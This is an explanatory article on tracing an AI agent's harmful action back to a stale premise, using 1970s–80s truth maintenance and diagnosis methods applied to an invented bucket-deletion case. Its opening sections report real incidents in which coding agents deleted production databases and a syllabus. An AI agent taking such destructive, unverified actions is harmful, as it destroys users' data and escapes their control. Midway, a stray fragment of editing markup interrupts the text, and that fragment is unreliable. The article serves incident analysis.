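# Tracing an AI agent's harmful action to a stored premise: dependency-directed backtracking after an incident

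## What an investigator wants to know after an agent has done harm

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading inputs, calling software tools and acting on the results. Some agents also keep notes between sessions. When an agent deletes data it should have kept, or gives advice that brings a website down, the cause may be a statement it read much earlier, such as a line in an old document or one of its own notes. An investigator would need to trace the harm back to that statement. Artificial intelligence researchers worked on a similar problem in the 1970s, when reasoning programs had to find out which of their assumptions had led to a contradiction.

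In March 2026 Amazon briefly described such a case publicly, after several outages had hit its retail website and app within a week. The company said that none of the outages involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The engineer acted on the tool's advice, so a human judgement came between the wiki and the outage. The company also named a document as the source without publishing a trace. Its one public sentence on the matter does not identify the wiki page, quote the advice, or say which of the outages followed from it. Amazon may well have a fuller record internally, since it has reviewed its incidents for two decades in a process it calls Correction of Error.

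The press gave a different account. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in a single week, one of which shut shoppers out of checkout for six hours. The newspaper also saw two versions of an internal document. The earlier one named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone removed the reference before staff met to discuss the outages. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds that Amazon first attributed an outage that month to "a software code deployment". Amazon denied a further report that senior engineers would now have to approve junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes, and it says the Financial Times has since corrected some of its assertions.

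Even the key sentence exists in two versions. Amazon's page has "an AI tool", while Roytburg quotes the company as writing "an agent". The discrepancy is small, but an investigator would want to resolve it. An agent that reads a wiki page, stores a note about it and consults the note weeks later leaves a much longer trail than an assistant that summarises the page on request, and there are more places where a record could be missing.

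In other incidents, no engineer stood between the agent and the harm. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased the live system behind engineer Alexey Grigorev's website, including a database with years of course data. (Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff.) Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live system as duplicates to clean up. Cleaning up duplicates is sensible, but the premise that these were duplicates was false.

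### Context, tools and memory

On each call, the language model inside an agent receives one body of text, its context, and produces more text in reply. As well as the user's question, the context includes system instructions, tools, external data and the message history, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*.

By default, the model's interface keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the developer's software resends the whole conversation with every request, although a feature still in testing lets the server hold the conversation for a short time. This helps an investigator, because everything the model had about this particular company and this particular disk, beyond what it learned in training, was in a specific text that a program assembled. However, the program can also insert earlier "replies" that the model never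 wrote, so a line under the model's name is weak evidence of what the model produced.

An AI agent acts through tool calls. The model outputs a structured request, such as the name of a delete function and the name of a folder. Other software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it and may make another request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own. "The agent deleted the folder" therefore means that a model requested the deletion and a program with the necessary permissions carried it out.

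Documents enter the context through retrieval, in which software searches a store of text and copies in whatever matches. Some systems do this before the model starts. Others give the model only a file path or a link, and the model loads the text with a tool when the task seems to need it. For example, when Claude, Anthropic's model, searches a user's past chats, the searches appear in the conversation as tool calls.

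A memory entry is text that an agent stores in one session and can read in a later one. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the entries are ordinary files in a directory. When a developer switches the tool on, the interface adds an instruction to the model's context to look at the directory before doing anything else. The model lists the files, opens one whose name looks relevant, and receives its contents as a tool result. In Anthropic's example, an agent answering a customer service ticket opens a file of guidelines that it finds in the directory. A note written weeks ago can therefore enter the context alongside the day's instructions and readings, and the file operations don't check whether it is still true.

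The agent may also retrieve the note without a record of its origin, because the command that creates a memory file takes a path and the text to store but has no field for a source. An agent can write "source: the storage wiki" into the note, but the format does not require it. The agent that reads the note is also not always the one that wrote it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents share, though that product also offers audit logs.

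Text also leaves the context over a long task. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the agent may replace it with a summary, a step engineers call compaction, or drop the raw output of old tool calls. Some agents hand parts of the work to subordinate agents. According to Anthropic, these read tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and often return a summary of one or two thousand. So a statement can be reworded two or three times before an agent acts on it, and by then the original may no longer be in the context.

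### Four questions in one

People who ask what caused an incident are usually asking several questions at once, and it helps to separate them because each needs different evidence.

An investigator will want to know what was in the agent's context. In Amazon's incident, that would be the exact wiki text the tool received that day, plus everything else in the same call. If the software kept this text, anyone with access can look it up.

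An investigator wants to know what information the model used, and the contents of its context are not enough to show this. According to Anthropic, all models to some degree recall information less accurately as their context grows, so a correct warning deep in a long document may have had no effect. A model can also draw a conclusion that no document contains, from the name of a folder or from general knowledge.

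An investigator can ask the agent why it acted, but the answer is another output that needs explaining. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware reported that the deletion took one request and nine seconds. The cloud provider later restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for its reasons, the reply included the words "I guessed instead of verifying", which the Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes. That may be accurate, but the agent composed it after the event, in response to a question about what it had done wrong. Another agent, in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law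 professor's entire syllabus*, attributed its deletion to carelessness. Even if that is true, carelessness isn't a premise that someone can look up in a wiki and correct.

An investigator wants to know what would have changed the outcome, which means comparing what happened with something that did not happen. Amazon's account leaves room for several answers, all of which could be right. An up-to-date wiki might have prevented the outage, and so might an engineer who checked the advice first. Amazon stressed that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. A model may also have relied on a document whose removal would not have changed its action, because other text in the context was enough to produce it. This is called overdetermination.

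*Who is responsible?* Amazon was firmest on this point, writing of "user error" and calling the cause unrelated to AI. Roytburg's article leans the other way and emphasizes the company's push to get its engineers to adopt the tools. Responsibility for the outage could fall on the engineer, whoever let the wiki go stale, or the managers, depending on their duties, their contracts and what each could reasonably have known. In remarks to Nolan and in an earlier write-up, Grigorev admitted having "over‑relied on the AI agent" and having removed the safety checks that should have stopped the deletion. He was both admitting fault and making a claim about what would have changed the outcome, two questions that are easy to confuse.

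A trace can provide facts for an argument about responsibility, but it cannot settle the argument. It should cover what was in the context, how the model used it, and which changes would have led to a different result.

### The deleted order archive

An invented case is easier to analyze than Amazon's because we can know every fact in it. In this one, an online retailer has an agent manage its cloud storage. The files are kept in named containers called buckets. Some are scratch buckets, which hold temporary files that anyone may delete.

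The agent has a standing instruction, P1, to clear scratch buckets when disk use passes 90 per cent. A monitoring tool shows disk use at 94 per cent (T1). The agent searches the company wiki for something to clear and finds an old page, D1, that lists the bucket orders-archive as scratch. An entry in the agent's memory directory, M1, also lists it as scratch. The agent infers that the bucket is scratch (S) and deletes it (A). Afterwards the company discovers that orders-archive held the only copy of its customers' orders (F).

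| Label | What it is | Content |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Standing instruction | Clear scratch buckets when disk use passes 90 per cent |
| T1 | Tool output | Disk use is 94 per cent |
| D1 | Old wiki page | orders-archive is scratch |
| M1 | Memory entry | orders-archive is scratch |
| S | The agent's inference | The bucket is scratch |
| A | The agent's action | Delete the bucket |
| F | Fact found afterwards | The bucket held the only copy of the orders |

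S and F cannot both be true, because a bucket that holds the only copy of the orders is not a bucket of temporary files. Neither P1 nor T1 conflicts with F. The reading was correct, and plenty of companies might give the same instruction. But if the reading had been 80 per cent, the instruction would not have applied and the orders would presumably still exist. T1 therefore affected the outcome even though it was true, and an investigator who asked only what would have changed the result might blame the disk reading.

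That leaves the wiki page and the memory entry, which are both wrong. Both were in the context, so the question about records is easy to answer. It is much harder to tell whether the agent relied on the page, the entry or both. S may not appear in the records. The agent may have written "orders-archive is scratch, so it can go" before it requested the deletion, or it may have requested the deletion without writing that step down, in which case the investigator has to infer it. And if someone restored the morning's state, removed the wiki page and ran the agent again, the memory entry would still support the same deletion.

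The investigator does not yet know that M1 came from D1. Some weeks earlier, while working on another task, the agent had read the wiki page and stored its claim about the bucket as a note, without the source. That morning it read the same outdated page again. Anyone reading the morning's context would see the page and the note as two sources that agree, which are normally more credible than one.

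Dependency-directed backtracking, a procedure from 1970s work on reasoning programs, starts from a contradiction such as the one between S and F. It follows the recorded reasons for the conflicting beliefs back to the assumptions behind them.

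## How a truth maintenance system traces a contradiction to its assumptions

paper title's absence of one, so none is needed.
- The sentences are active and in normal order, and the neutral reference tone is unchanged.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman devised dependency-directed backtracking at MIT for a program that analyzed electronic circuits. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (1976; journal version 1977) describes EL, a set of rules written in a language named ARS. The program started from the known values in a circuit. Wherever it had enough values to apply a rule, such as Ohm's law, it calculated another value, which it then used to calculate more.

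Transistors complicated this because their equations depend on whether they are off, amplifying or fully on, and the program often could not determine the state without the voltages it was trying to calculate. It therefore guessed a state and continued. A wrong guess eventually led to a contradiction, such as two different values for one voltage, but by then the program might have made several more guesses, so it needed a way to find the wrong one.

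The usual method was chronological backtracking, in which a program undoes its latest choice and tries an alternative. Doyle (1976), in *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning*, objected that this normally takes a program through many sets of choices that are obviously irrelevant. Suppose a circuit has ten transistors with three possible states each, the program guesses their states in order, and no state of the tenth is compatible with its guess about the second. Chronological backtracking tries the other states of the tenth, then changes the ninth and tries the tenth again, and changes the eighth only after trying every state of the ninth. The third to ninth transistors have 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations of states, and the program may have to try all three states of the tenth under each combination before it revises the second. It would then fail 6,561 times because of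 the same guess.

*Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) gives a simpler example. A program has accepted 100 assertions, one after another, and adding the 101st reveals a contradiction. Working chronologically, the program withdraws the 100th assertion, adds the 101st again and checks whether the contradiction recurs. If it does, the program also withdraws the 99th, and so on. If the 101st conflicts only with the third, the program withdraws 98 assertions, one at a time, and then has to restore 97 of them. With a record of which assertions the contradiction came from, it could withdraw the third directly.

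Stallman and Sussman's program kept such a record. It attached a justification to each fact it deduced, naming the rule and the earlier facts that the rule had used. A user could read these justifications to see how the program had reached a result. After a contradiction, the program followed the justifications back to the guesses that had contributed to it and considered changing only those guesses.

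The program also stored each set of guesses that had failed together and rejected any later combination that contained such a set. If the second transistor cannot be off while the tenth is fully on, that one record rules out 6,561 of the circuit's 59,049 possible combinations, whatever states the other eight transistors are in. Zabih, McAllester and Chapman (1987) treat the method as a general way to prune searches and describe a programming language that applies it automatically. For an investigator, the justifications are more useful than the speed they make possible.

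### Nodes and justifications

Jon Doyle, then a graduate student at MIT, separated the record-keeping from the circuit program and made it its own component, the truth maintenance system (TMS). In *Truth Maintenance*, a look back over twelve years of work on these systems, McAllester (1990) considered this separation more influential than any particular mechanism in Doyle's design. Doyle's 1979 paper, "A Truth Maintenance System", gives the standard description of the TMS.

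The reasoning program, or problem solver, makes the inferences. It creates a node in the TMS for each statement it needs to track, and supplies a justification whenever it finds a reason for the statement. The TMS uses only the nodes and the links between them, not the wording of the statements, so it represents "the bucket is scratch" and "the meeting is at ten" as the same kind of object.

The basic type of justification has two lists of nodes, an in-list and an out-list. The justification is valid when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out. A node is in when it has at least one valid justification, with a restriction on circular reasons explained below, and out otherwise.

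If both lists are empty, nothing can make the justification invalid, and the node is a premise. If only the in-list has entries, the node is an ordinary deduction from other beliefs. An entry on the out-list means the program holds the belief partly because it lacks some other belief. Doyle calls a node an assumption when the justification currently supporting it has at least one entry on its out-list. "The shop is open" might be an assumption with "today is a public holiday" on its out-list. The program believes the shop is open until it has a reason to believe today is a holiday.

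*AMORD* (de Kleer, Doyle and colleagues, 1977), the manual for a programming language that used Doyle's system, shows how a programmer can rank assumptions by preference. In its example, a program assumes that a traffic signal is green, with "the signal is not green" on the out-list. If the program finds a reason to believe that the signal is not green, it assumes yellow instead. If it also finds a reason to believe that the signal is not yellow, it deduces from the two failed assumptions that the signal is red.

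A node is *in* when the program has a valid reason for the statement and *out* when it has none, and neither label establishes whether the statement is true. In Doyle's 1976 proposal, each fact has a separate negative with its own label. Before the storage agent has read anything about orders-archive, "it is scratch" and "it is not scratch" would both be *out*, because the program has no reason for either. Once the old wiki page supplies a reason, "it is scratch" becomes *in*, although it is false. Shapiro notes that no such program can guarantee the truth of what it contains, which is why some researchers prefer the name "belief revision" to "truth maintenance".

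To rule out circular reasons, the TMS requires every in node to have what Doyle calls well-founded support, a chain of justifications that does not loop back on itself. Suppose two wiki pages both list a bucket as scratch and each cites the other as its source. Labeling both nodes in would be consistent, because both justifications would be valid. Labeling both out would also be consistent, because neither justification would be valid. The TMS labels them out because their support is circular. According to Doyle, the designers of ARS found that if they stored only one derivation for each fact, backtracking could leave facts supporting each other in a circle, so they stored all the derivations.

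Out-lists also allow a kind of loop that no labelling can satisfy. A node with itself on its out-list would be in if it were out and out if it were in. Doyle had not managed to construct a natural example by 1976 and was not much worried by the problem.

A node can have several valid justifications at once. The TMS selects a non-circular one as the supporting justification. The nodes on that justification's lists have supporting justifications too, and following these back gives all the beliefs on which the node currently rests, which Doyle calls its foundations. In AMORD, the WHY command printed the current justification for a fact, and EXPLAIN printed the complete proof.

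### The backtracking procedure

Backtracking begins when a node that the problem solver has declared a contradiction becomes "in" (believed). The TMS must then make the node "out" (not believed) by withdrawing at least one of the assumptions that support it. Doyle's 1979 paper describes this process in four steps.

The TMS looks for the maximal assumptions, which are the assumptions in the contradiction's foundations that don't lie in the foundations of another assumption there. Suppose a program assumes that the company keeps its wiki up to date and, based on that, assumes that a particular page is right. If the page's claim leads to a contradiction, both assumptions are in the foundations, but only the one about the page is maximal. The TMS therefore considers withdrawing that assumption before the one about the wiki. This limits the number of beliefs lost, since withdrawing the assumption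 about the wiki could remove every belief that came from any of its pages.

The TMS records a new node, the nogood, which states that the maximal assumptions cannot all hold together. It supports the nogood with a special type of justification called a conditional proof, which is valid if the contradiction would follow from the assumptions, whether or not the program currently holds them. The nogood therefore stays in after the TMS withdraws one of the assumptions. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) gives this as the reason the program does not repeat the same failure.

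**The TMS chooses a culprit and justifies one of its denials.** The culprit is the assumption to withdraw, and its denials are the nodes on its out-list. The culprit was in because its denials were out, so the TMS withdraws it by bringing one of them in. If the maximal assumptions are A₁ to Aₙ, the culprit is Aᵢ and its denials are D₁ to Dₖ, the TMS gives one denial, Dⱼ, a new justification. The justification's in-list contains the nogood and all the assumptions except Aᵢ, and its out-list contains all the denials except Dⱼ.

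This has the form of a proof by contradiction, because the assumptions cannot all be true and the program still holds the others, so this one must be false. *An Assumption Based TMS* (Johan de Kleer, 1986) describes the same step as finding a missing justification that would remove the contradiction. If the culprit had more than one denial, the new justification has an out-list, so the chosen denial Dⱼ is itself an assumption, and the TMS can withdraw it later if the choice turns out to be a bad one.

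The new justification changes some labels, and the TMS works out which other beliefs change as a result. If some other argument still supports the contradiction, the contradiction stays in and the TMS starts again from the first step. It stops when the contradiction goes out or when no assumptions are left in the contradiction's foundations. In the second case, it reports to the problem solver that it cannot resolve the contradiction.

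### Scheduling a meeting

Doyle's example is a program that schedules a meeting, preferably at 10 a.m., in either room 813 or room 801. It starts with four nodes. N-1 is "the meeting is at ten", and its out-list contains N-2, "the meeting is not at ten". N-3 is "the meeting is in room 813", and its out-list contains N-4, "the meeting is in room 801". Neither N-2 nor N-4 has a justification, so both are out, and the program schedules the meeting for ten in room 813.

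The problem solver then finds that another meeting already has room 813 at that time. It creates node N-5 with N-1 and N-3 on its in-list and declares N-5 a contradiction. The TMS traces N-5 back to N-1 and N-3. Both are assumptions and neither depends on the other, so both are maximal. The TMS creates the nogood N-6 to record that N-1 and N-3 cannot both hold.

In Doyle's example, the TMS picks N-3, which puts the meeting in room 813, as the culprit. The only denial of N-3 is N-4, which puts the meeting in room 801, so the TMS gives N-4 a justification with N-6 and N-1 on the in-list. This brings N-4 in and takes N-3 and the contradiction out, so the meeting is now at ten in room 801.

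Room 801 then turns out to be unavailable. The problem solver creates N-7, with N-4 on its in-list, and declares this a contradiction too. The TMS follows N-7 back to N-4 and from there to N-6 and N-1. It cannot choose N-4 as the culprit, because N-4's justification has an empty out-list, which makes it a deduction. The nogood N-6 is not an assumption either, so the only possible culprit is N-1, the time.

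The TMS records a second nogood, N-8, which rules out N-1, and uses it to justify N-2, "the meeting is not at ten". N-1 goes out. N-4, the belief that the meeting is in room 801, depended on N-1, so it goes out too, as does N-7. Since nothing now supports room 801, the assumption of room 813 is valid again.

| Node | Statement | At the start | After the first repair | After the second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
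| N-1 | The meeting is at ten | in | in | out |
| N-2 | The meeting is not at ten | out | out | in |
| N-3 | The meeting is in room 813 | in | out | in |
| N-4 | The meeting is in room 801 | out | in | out |
| N-5 | Contradiction: room 813 is taken at ten | not yet created | out | out |
| N-6 | Nogood: N-1 and N-3 cannot both hold | not yet created | in | in |
| N-7 | Contradiction: room 801 is unavailable | not yet created | not yet created | out |
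| N-8 | Nogood: N-1 cannot hold | not yet created | not yet created | in |

The program had moved the meeting to room 801 only because it assumed the meeting was at ten o'clock. The justification for N-4 recorded this, which is why a problem with the room led to a change in the time. N-2 only rules out ten, so the program still has no time for the meeting, and the problem solver has to propose one.

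In this example, picking the wrong culprit adds only one more round. If the TMS had picked the time in the first round, it would have reached the same labels for N-1 to N-4 straight away. The meeting would have stayed in room 813 at some other time, and the problem with room 801 would not have arisen.

The example also shows that the outcome depends on what the problem solver enters. The earlier booking is the real reason for the first contradiction, but it has no node. N-5 rests only on N-1 and N-3, so the nogood N-6 depends on nothing else and behaves like a premise. If someone cancelled the earlier booking, the program would still rule out room 813 at ten. If the booking had a node on the in-list of N-5, the nogood would depend on it, and cancelling the booking would make the nogood go out and restore the original plan.

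### The order archive in Doyle's notation

The agent that deleted orders-archive had no TMS. To use one, a problem solver would have had to supply justifications like these:

| Node | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| P1: the standing instruction | empty | empty |
| T1: the disk reading | empty | empty |
| D1: the wiki page's claim | empty | "The page is out of date" |
| M1: the memory entry's claim | empty | "The memory entry is wrong" |
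| S: the bucket is scratch (first reason) | D1 | empty |
| S: the bucket is scratch (second reason) | M1 | empty |
| A: delete the bucket | P1, T1, S | empty |
| F: the bucket held the only copy of the orders | empty | empty |
| Contradiction | S, F | empty |

The TMS starts its trace from the contradiction between S and F, not from the deletion. P1 and T1 are reasons for the deletion but not for believing that the bucket was scratch, so the TMS never reaches them and cannot trace the contradiction to the disk reading.

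S has two valid justifications, and the TMS follows whichever one it has selected as the support. Suppose it has selected the one from the wiki page. The TMS finds a single assumption, D1, records a nogood and justifies "the page is out of date", so D1 goes out. The memory entry still supports S, so S and the contradiction both stay in. On the second round, the TMS reaches M1 and withdraws it too, and S goes out.

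The fourth step therefore handles overdetermination, as long as both reasons are recorded. If the problem solver had also recorded that the note came from the wiki page, by putting D1 on the in-list of M1, both arguments for S would have depended on D1, and withdrawing D1 would have removed both in one round.

The TMS would record that the page was out of date even if its author had typed the wrong bucket name the day before, because "out of date" was the only denial the problem solver had provided. Both nogoods also rest on F. If someone found a second copy of the orders and removed F, the nogoods would go out, the program would again have no reason to doubt the page, and "orders-archive is scratch" would come back in. The TMS only keeps track of reasons, so it would restore this belief even though a second copy does not make the bucket scratch.

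The system can trace a contradiction only if someone has declared it. The AMORD manual states, "All contradictions must be explicitly declared." Asserting a statement and its negation does not produce one automatically. Doyle's 1976 proposal was stricter and counted a fact and its negative both being in as a contradiction. S and F are not even each other's negation, so the problem solver has to supply the knowledge that they conflict.

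How the problem solver enters a statement also determines whether the TMS can withdraw it. Suppose it had entered the wiki page's claim as a premise, on the grounds that the agent had read it. With M1 derived from D1, the contradiction would not depend on any assumption. The TMS would report that it could not resolve the conflict and would leave the false claim in place. The backtracking procedure never withdraws a premise, though a person could still remove the claim by hand with AMORD's RETRACT command.

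Truth maintenance systems differ in which beliefs they can blame for a contradiction. McAllester describes a general interface for systems without out-lists. A user supplies a set of premises with each question, and the system can blame a contradiction on some of them. In a program that diagnoses cars, the premises are observations of a particular car, so the system can blame a mechanic's wrong reading. The general rules about engines are separate, and once a user has added a rule, nothing can remove it, even if it is wrong.

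The danger is greater when the true statement is an assumption and the false one is a premise. The company might believe that the bucket held the only copy of the orders because nobody has found another. In Doyle's notation, F would be an assumption with "another copy exists" on its out-list. If the wiki page's claim were a premise, F would be the only assumption the TMS could withdraw. It would mark "another copy exists" as believed, and the program would continue as if the orders were safe.

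If D1 and F were both assumptions, the nogood would contain both, and the TMS would have to choose which to reject. Doyle's 1979 implementation chose at random. With two candidates, it would reject the true statement half the time, and unlike the scheduling program, it might never reach another contradiction that corrected the mistake. Doyle acknowledged that random choice was good enough only for the simplest problems. Almost twenty years later, Shapiro still found it "much less clear" how to choose a culprit than how to find the candidates, and described one system that showed them to the user. Doyle's procedure also finds its candidates one argument at a time, whereas de Kleer's 1986 system keeps, for each belief, a list of all the sets of assumptions sufficient to derive it.

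## Listing every set of premises that could be responsible, and choosing among them

Johan de Kleer, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, wrote programs that troubleshoot electronic circuits, and Doyle's TMS frustrated him. A troubleshooter often wants to compare explanations that exclude each other, such as a fault in one transistor or a fault in another. The TMS kept a single consistent set of beliefs, so a program had to give up one explanation to work on the other. Returning to the first was also awkward because, according to *An Assumption Based TMS*, the only direct way to change an assumption was to introduce a contradiction, which the program could not remove afterwards.

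De Kleer's assumption-based TMS, or ATMS, keeps all the alternatives at once. The problem solver marks some statements as assumptions, which are open to doubt, and supplies justifications as before, although in the basic system these have no out-lists. For each belief, the ATMS computes a label, which is a list of environments. Each environment is a set of assumptions that, together with the justifications, is enough to derive the belief. If either a sign on the door or a call to the owner is enough to show that a shop is open, the label of "the shop is open" has two environments with one assumption each. If the program needs both, the label has one environment with two assumptions.

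### How the system builds a label

De Kleer required every label to be sound, consistent, complete and minimal. A label is sound if each of its environments leads to the belief, and consistent if none of them leads to a contradiction. It is complete if every consistent set of assumptions that leads to the belief contains one of the listed environments. It is minimal if no listed environment contains another, so if the sign alone is enough, the label does not also list the sign together with the weather.

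One of de Kleer's examples shows how labels combine. A program has derived x + y = 1, with the label {A, B} and {B, C, D}, and x = 1, with the label {A, C} and {D, E}. It has also recorded the nogood {A, B, E}. It now deduces y = 0, which needs both equations, so the ATMS takes one environment from each label and merges the two, in every combination:

- {A, B} with {A, C} gives {A, B, C}.
- {A, B} with {D, E} gives {A, B, D, E}, which the ATMS drops because it contains the nogood.
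- {B, C, D} with {A, C} gives {A, B, C, D}, which it drops because {A, B, C} is already enough.
- {B, C, D} with {D, E} gives {B, C, D, E}.

The label of y = 0 is therefore {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}. When a belief has several justifications, the ATMS does this for each one, pools the results and prunes again. When the new conclusion is a contradiction, each environment in its label becomes a nogood, and the ATMS removes that environment and every larger set containing it from the labels of all other beliefs.

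That last step is right for a program deciding what to believe now, but it can erase the premises an investigator is looking for. Suppose the company enters as beyond doubt the fact that orders-archive held the only copy of the orders (F). The wiki page (D1) and the memory entry (M1) then each lead to a contradiction. The ATMS strikes both from the label of "the bucket is scratch" (S), which leaves that label and the label of the deletion (A) empty. The graph now contains no consistent reason to delete the bucket, although the agent had two that morning. To recover them, the investigator has to compute the deletion's label from a graph without F.

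The amount of computation depends on how many environments the system has to examine. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets. De Kleer nevertheless considered the ATMS practical with a thousand assumptions, because it stores only minimal environments and minimal nogoods instead of building the full list. He argued that it is hard to construct a problem that makes the system examine all 2ⁿ sets, unless setting up the problem takes that much work or the problem has that many solutions.

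Labels can still grow exponentially in ordinary situations. If an action has ten conditions and two documents support each one, there are only 20 assumptions, but the action's label has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal environments. With thirty conditions and sixty documents, it has more than a billion. An investigator who marks every sentence in an agent's context as open to doubt could easily end up with a list too long to compute or read.

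### The smallest sets that break every environment

A label lists a conclusion's environments, the sets of assumptions that were each enough to produce it. An investigator also wants to know which assumptions, if removed, would have left the conclusion without support. Shapiro notes that deleting a derived belief from an ATMS means deleting at least one assumption from each of its environments. The deleted assumptions form a hitting set of the environments, a set that shares at least one member with each of them. A hitting set is minimal if none of its members can be left out.

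*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) uses hitting sets to find faulty components in a device. The method starts from a description of how the device behaves when every component works, and an observation that conflicts with that description. A conflict set is a group of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components that, if faulty, would explain the observation. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

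His example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, since the total is two. The faulty circuit outputs 1 and 0. The wrong sum digit comes from gates X₁ and X₂, so they cannot both be working. The carry digit is also wrong, so X₁, A₂ and O₁ cannot all be working. The conflict sets are therefore {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, A₂, O₁}, and their minimal hitting sets are {X₁}, {X₂, A₂} and {X₂, O₁}. Either X₁ alone is faulty, or X₂ is faulty along with A₂ or O₁. The pair {X₁, X₂} also hits both conflict sets, but it is not minimal because X₁ alone does.

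Reiter's algorithm finds these sets by building a tree. It starts with one conflict set and makes a branch for each member. On each branch, it looks for a conflict set that the branch has not yet hit and splits the branch again, one for each member of that set. A branch ends when it has hit every conflict set. The algorithm builds the tree level by level, so it finds the diagnoses with the fewest components first.

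Reiter also described shortcuts for pruning the tree, and one of them had a bug. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989), in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, gave a collection of five sets, {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, whose minimal hitting sets are {a, b} and {b, c}. Pruning can lose {a, b} because two branches lead to it, and the algorithm closes one as a duplicate and later removes the other as redundant. Their corrected version lets the two branches share a node, which stays in the tree when one branch is removed. In an incident investigation, the original bug could have left a set of possibly responsible premises off the list.

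Siddiqi and Huang, who study how to find circuit faults with few measurements, point out that the number of diagnoses can grow exponentially with the number of components, although only one matches the actual faults. But an action with many environments can have few minimal hitting sets. The action with ten conditions has 1,024 environments but only ten minimal hitting sets, each made up of the two documents that support one condition.

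### The deleted archive, worked by hand

Suppose someone had recorded every inference the storage agent made. The investigator marks four statements as assumptions: the standing instruction (P1), the disk reading (T1), the wiki page's claim (D1) and the memory entry's claim (M1). This choice matters because a premise in an ATMS holds whatever else the program assumes, so it never appears in a label. If the investigator had instead entered P1 and T1 as premises, as in the table for Doyle's system, the trace could not have shown that the deletion depended on them.

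Either the page or the note is enough to support S, so the label of S contains two sets, {D1} and {M1}. The deletion depends on P1, T1 and S together. Merging their labels gives {P1, T1, D1} and {P1, T1, M1}, and the ATMS keeps both because neither contains the other.

We can find the minimal hitting sets by trying each member of {P1, T1, D1}. P1 and T1 are also in the other environment, {P1, T1, M1}, so {P1} and {T1} are each hitting sets. D1 is not in that environment, so it has to be combined with a statement that is. Adding P1 or T1 would produce a set that isn't minimal, which leaves M1. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {P1}, {T1} and {M1, D1}. Retracting every statement in any one of them would leave the deletion unsupported, but two of the sets involve statements with nothing wrong with them.

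Starting from the contradiction between S and F gives a different result. P1 and T1 are not used to derive S. With F held fixed, as Reiter holds his observations fixed, the environments of the contradiction are {M1} and {D1}. The only minimal hitting set is {M1, D1}, so both must be removed.

The write record shows that the agent copied M1 from D1 some weeks earlier. Once this record is added, M1 changes from an assumption to a conclusion with the label {D1}. Both routes to S then start from the page, so S has the single environment {D1}, and D1 is the only remaining candidate.

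This works only if the page has one node. De Kleer insisted that the problem solver attach identical statements to the same node, since many of the system's advantages disappear otherwise. An agent's logs would probably show two readings of the page, weeks apart. An investigator who gave each reading its own node would again see two sources in agreement. But if someone had edited the page between the readings, two nodes would be correct.

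The result also depends on which contradiction the investigator states. The investigator might instead trace the loss of the orders, which happened because the agent deleted the bucket and no other copy existed (F). F then appears in every environment, so {F} becomes a hitting set. A second copy would have prevented the loss even if the agent had still deleted the bucket.

| Starting point | Environments | Minimal hitting sets |
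|---|---|---|
| The deletion, A | {P1, T1, M1}, {P1, T1, D1} | {P1}, {T1}, {M1, D1} |
| S against F, with F fixed | {M1}, {D1} | {M1, D1} |
| The same, with the write record | {D1} | {D1} |
| S against F, with F open to doubt | {M1, F}, {D1, F} | {F}, {M1, D1} |
| The loss of the orders | {P1, T1, M1, F}, {P1, T1, D1, F} | {P1}, {T1}, {F}, {M1, D1} |

These traces are all correct, but they answer different questions. An investigator who wants to know why the agent held a false belief should start from S and F, and one who wants to know how to prevent the next deletion should start from A or from the loss. A report is misleading if it presents the answer to one question as the answer to another.

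### The nearest assumption and the earliest source

Doyle's procedure starts with the assumptions nearest the contradiction, which suits a program that only needs to carry on reasoning. Suppose the agent had not reread the wiki page that morning, and the note was its only reason for S. In Doyle's notation, the note would be an assumption that depends on the page. The TMS would withdraw the note but leave the page among its beliefs, where it could mislead the next agent that read it.

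An investigator would usually want to trace the action back to the page. De Kleer's system is better suited to this because its labels cover every argument and go back to the underlying assumptions.

But keeping only minimal environments can also hide a route to S. Suppose the investigator adds an assumption C, that the agent copied the page correctly. The route through the note now needs {D1, C}, while the direct route needs only {D1}. The ATMS drops the larger environment, so the label of S shows no sign of the note, although the note is still in the agent's memory. To see every argument, the investigator has to keep the justifications as well as the labels.

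Recent research on failures in multi-agent language-model systems also favors the earliest source, though it usually looks for a faulty step rather than a faulty statement. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that correcting any one of several steps may have this effect, and chooses the earliest because the annotators of Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs, did so. This is a reasonable convention for scoring, but it doesn't show that the earliest step deserves more blame than a later one.

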